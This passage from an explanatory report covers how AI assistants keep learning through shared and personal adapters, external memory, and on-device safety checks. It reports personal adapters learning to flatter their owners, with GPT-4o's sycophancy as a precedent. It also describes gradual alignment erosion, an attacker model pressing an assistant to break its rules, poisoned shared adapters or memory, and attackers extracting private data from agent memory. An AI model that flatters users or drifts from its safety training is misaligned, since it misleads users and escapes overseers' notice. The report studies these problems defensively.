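Pairing a shared adapter with a personal one resembles MELLODDY's shared trunk and private heads, but in MELLODDY each drug company chose what its own head would predict. With two adapters, the training program determines what each one learns. Both learn from the same text towards the same goal, and nothing in Shen and colleagues' formula steers private facts into the personal adapter. Clipping and noise limit how much of a private fact the shared adapter can reveal.

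A user could delete the personal adapter or stop training it without affecting anyone else. The operator still writes the training program, combines the shared adapters and supplies the base model. By replacing the base model, the operator can undo the user's local choices. Chen and colleagues studied what happens to personal adapters when a phone's maker does this. The old adapter no longer fits, because the new model may have different layers and a different vocabulary.

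In a test using 19 people's film-tagging habits, falling back on the maker's standard adapter lowered accuracy by 15.4 percentage points in one upgrade and 12.1 in another. In a milder update, the old adapter still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 23 per cent of the model's previously correct answers became wrong.

Their remedy, Heirloom, uses the old personal model as a teacher. The phone records the old model's answers to stored film descriptions, unloads that model, and trains a new adapter to give the same answers. This doesn't require the user's original tags. For the larger model, it took 38 minutes and 20 per cent of the battery on one phone. Across three upgrades, accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of full retraining on the user's tags. But the phone needs both the old model and the new one during the upgrade, so the user depends on the maker to keep the old model available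 long enough.

### Is local control safe for the user?

A private adapter can also go wrong in private. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, identify six ways this could happen:

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Amplified bias | Training on skewed local data widens gaps between demographic groups |
| Misplaced confidence | The model becomes surer of wrong answers |
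| Fairness collapse | The shared model works increasingly well for some clients and badly for others |
| Adaptation misalignment | Fitting local data weakens general abilities or safety |
| Out-of-domain degradation | The model gets worse outside the user's usual subjects |
| Alignment erosion | Small losses of safety or reliability build up over many rounds |

The server's operator may miss all of these because it cannot read local answers, and averages hide problems that affect few clients. Alignment erosion is especially easy to miss because each step can look minor, as with Composer's frequent releases. Oh and Bui also cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can compromise a model's safety training.

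The paper reviews twelve sets of tests, six for federated systems and six for centralised ones. None of the federated sets directly measured alignment erosion, and none covered misplaced confidence. The centralised sets measured more of these problems but needed direct access to the model. The paper is an argument and a review, with no experiment to show how often silent failures occur. But it does undermine the idea that an adapter is safe for the phone's owner just because it stays on the phone.

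The owner of a personal adapter may be poorly placed to notice when it fails. If someone repeatedly rewards an assistant for agreeing with them, their adapter could learn to flatter them. When OpenAI made GPT-4o flatter everyone, people could compare their experiences and complain. If an adapter flattered only its owner, there would be no public pattern to notice, and the owner might like the change.

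After each training session, the phone could test its model on a fixed set of safety questions and compare the answers with those of the unmodified model. It could then warn the owner or restore an earlier adapter without sending any conversations to the operator. The test has to run on the phone because each owner combines the shared adapter with a different personal one. But someone would have to choose the questions, and an operator that could disable any adapter that failed the test would regain much of the control that the personal adapter gave the owner.

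### Turning one assistant's work into weight updates

Continual learning does not require a federation. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that updates a single assistant while people use it. The service stores each interaction with a score, repeatedly trains an adapter on batches of stored interactions, and loads the new adapter into the running assistant.

The test used Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 100 scenarios in five groups. The assistant had to follow complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, adjusting its attacks as the assistant improved. Without any learning, the assistant kept to its rules 27.2 per cent of the time. Putting examples of earlier scenarios in its prompt did not help (24.1 per cent). The best method of updating its weights reached 75.2 per cent, with about half as much forgetting as the prompt method. On groups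 of scenarios the assistant had not yet seen, it scored 61.2 per cent with this method and 28.3 per cent with the prompt method.

These gains came partly from reusing interactions. With the best training method, an interaction stayed in the store for up to 50 updates, so a single conversation could change the weights many times. Google's keyboard system, by contrast, limited each phone to a few contributions in a whole training run. The loop that Fallah and colleagues describe includes no test that an adapter must pass before it goes live. If many customers shared one adapter, a malicious customer's conversation could affect the others almost at once.

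### Facts in memory, skills in weights

The assistant in that experiment had to learn the skill of resisting manipulation. Facts that change often are better suited to the erasable memory that *RADE* recommends. The framework adds a layer of rules between that memory and the weights, covering who may write to the memory, where each entry came from, when it expires and how to delete it. Lessons would move into the weights only once they had proved stable. The proposal is conceptual, and its developers have not tested it.

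If a regulator halved the recommended dose of a drug, an operator could replace the entry in memory the same day, with its source and date, and restore the old entry if the announcement turned out to be a mistake. Training the new dose into the weights would take many examples and might disturb other answers. Training could change the weights so that the model looks up doses rather than recalling them, which would remain useful after the next change.

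| Where the lesson is stored | Whom it affects | How to undo it | If the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | Everyone who uses it | Restore an older version and lose later lessons | Retrain it |
| Personal adapter | One user | Restore an older version or delete it | Retrain it or transfer its behaviour |
| Outside memory | Everyone whose assistant consults it | Delete the entry | Often keep using it |

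*Learning on the Job* (2026) supports the last point. Its agents had frozen weights and stored what they learned outside the model, and those stores remained useful when a different model replaced the original. A user with such a store would depend less on the maker of the base model than a user with a personal adapter would.

A false entry in a shared memory can take effect immediately, with no averaging to dilute it, so permission to write to that memory can be as powerful as permission to change the weights. *RADE* also cites research in which attackers extracted private information from agents' memories.

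*RADE* proposes measuring drift after changes to the weights by giving the old and new versions the same requests and counting how often the type of response differs, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If 30 of 1,000 responses change, the drift is 3 per cent, and staff can inspect those 30. The measure would miss an assistant that started giving the wrong dose, because both versions would count as answering, so staff also need to check the content of answers.
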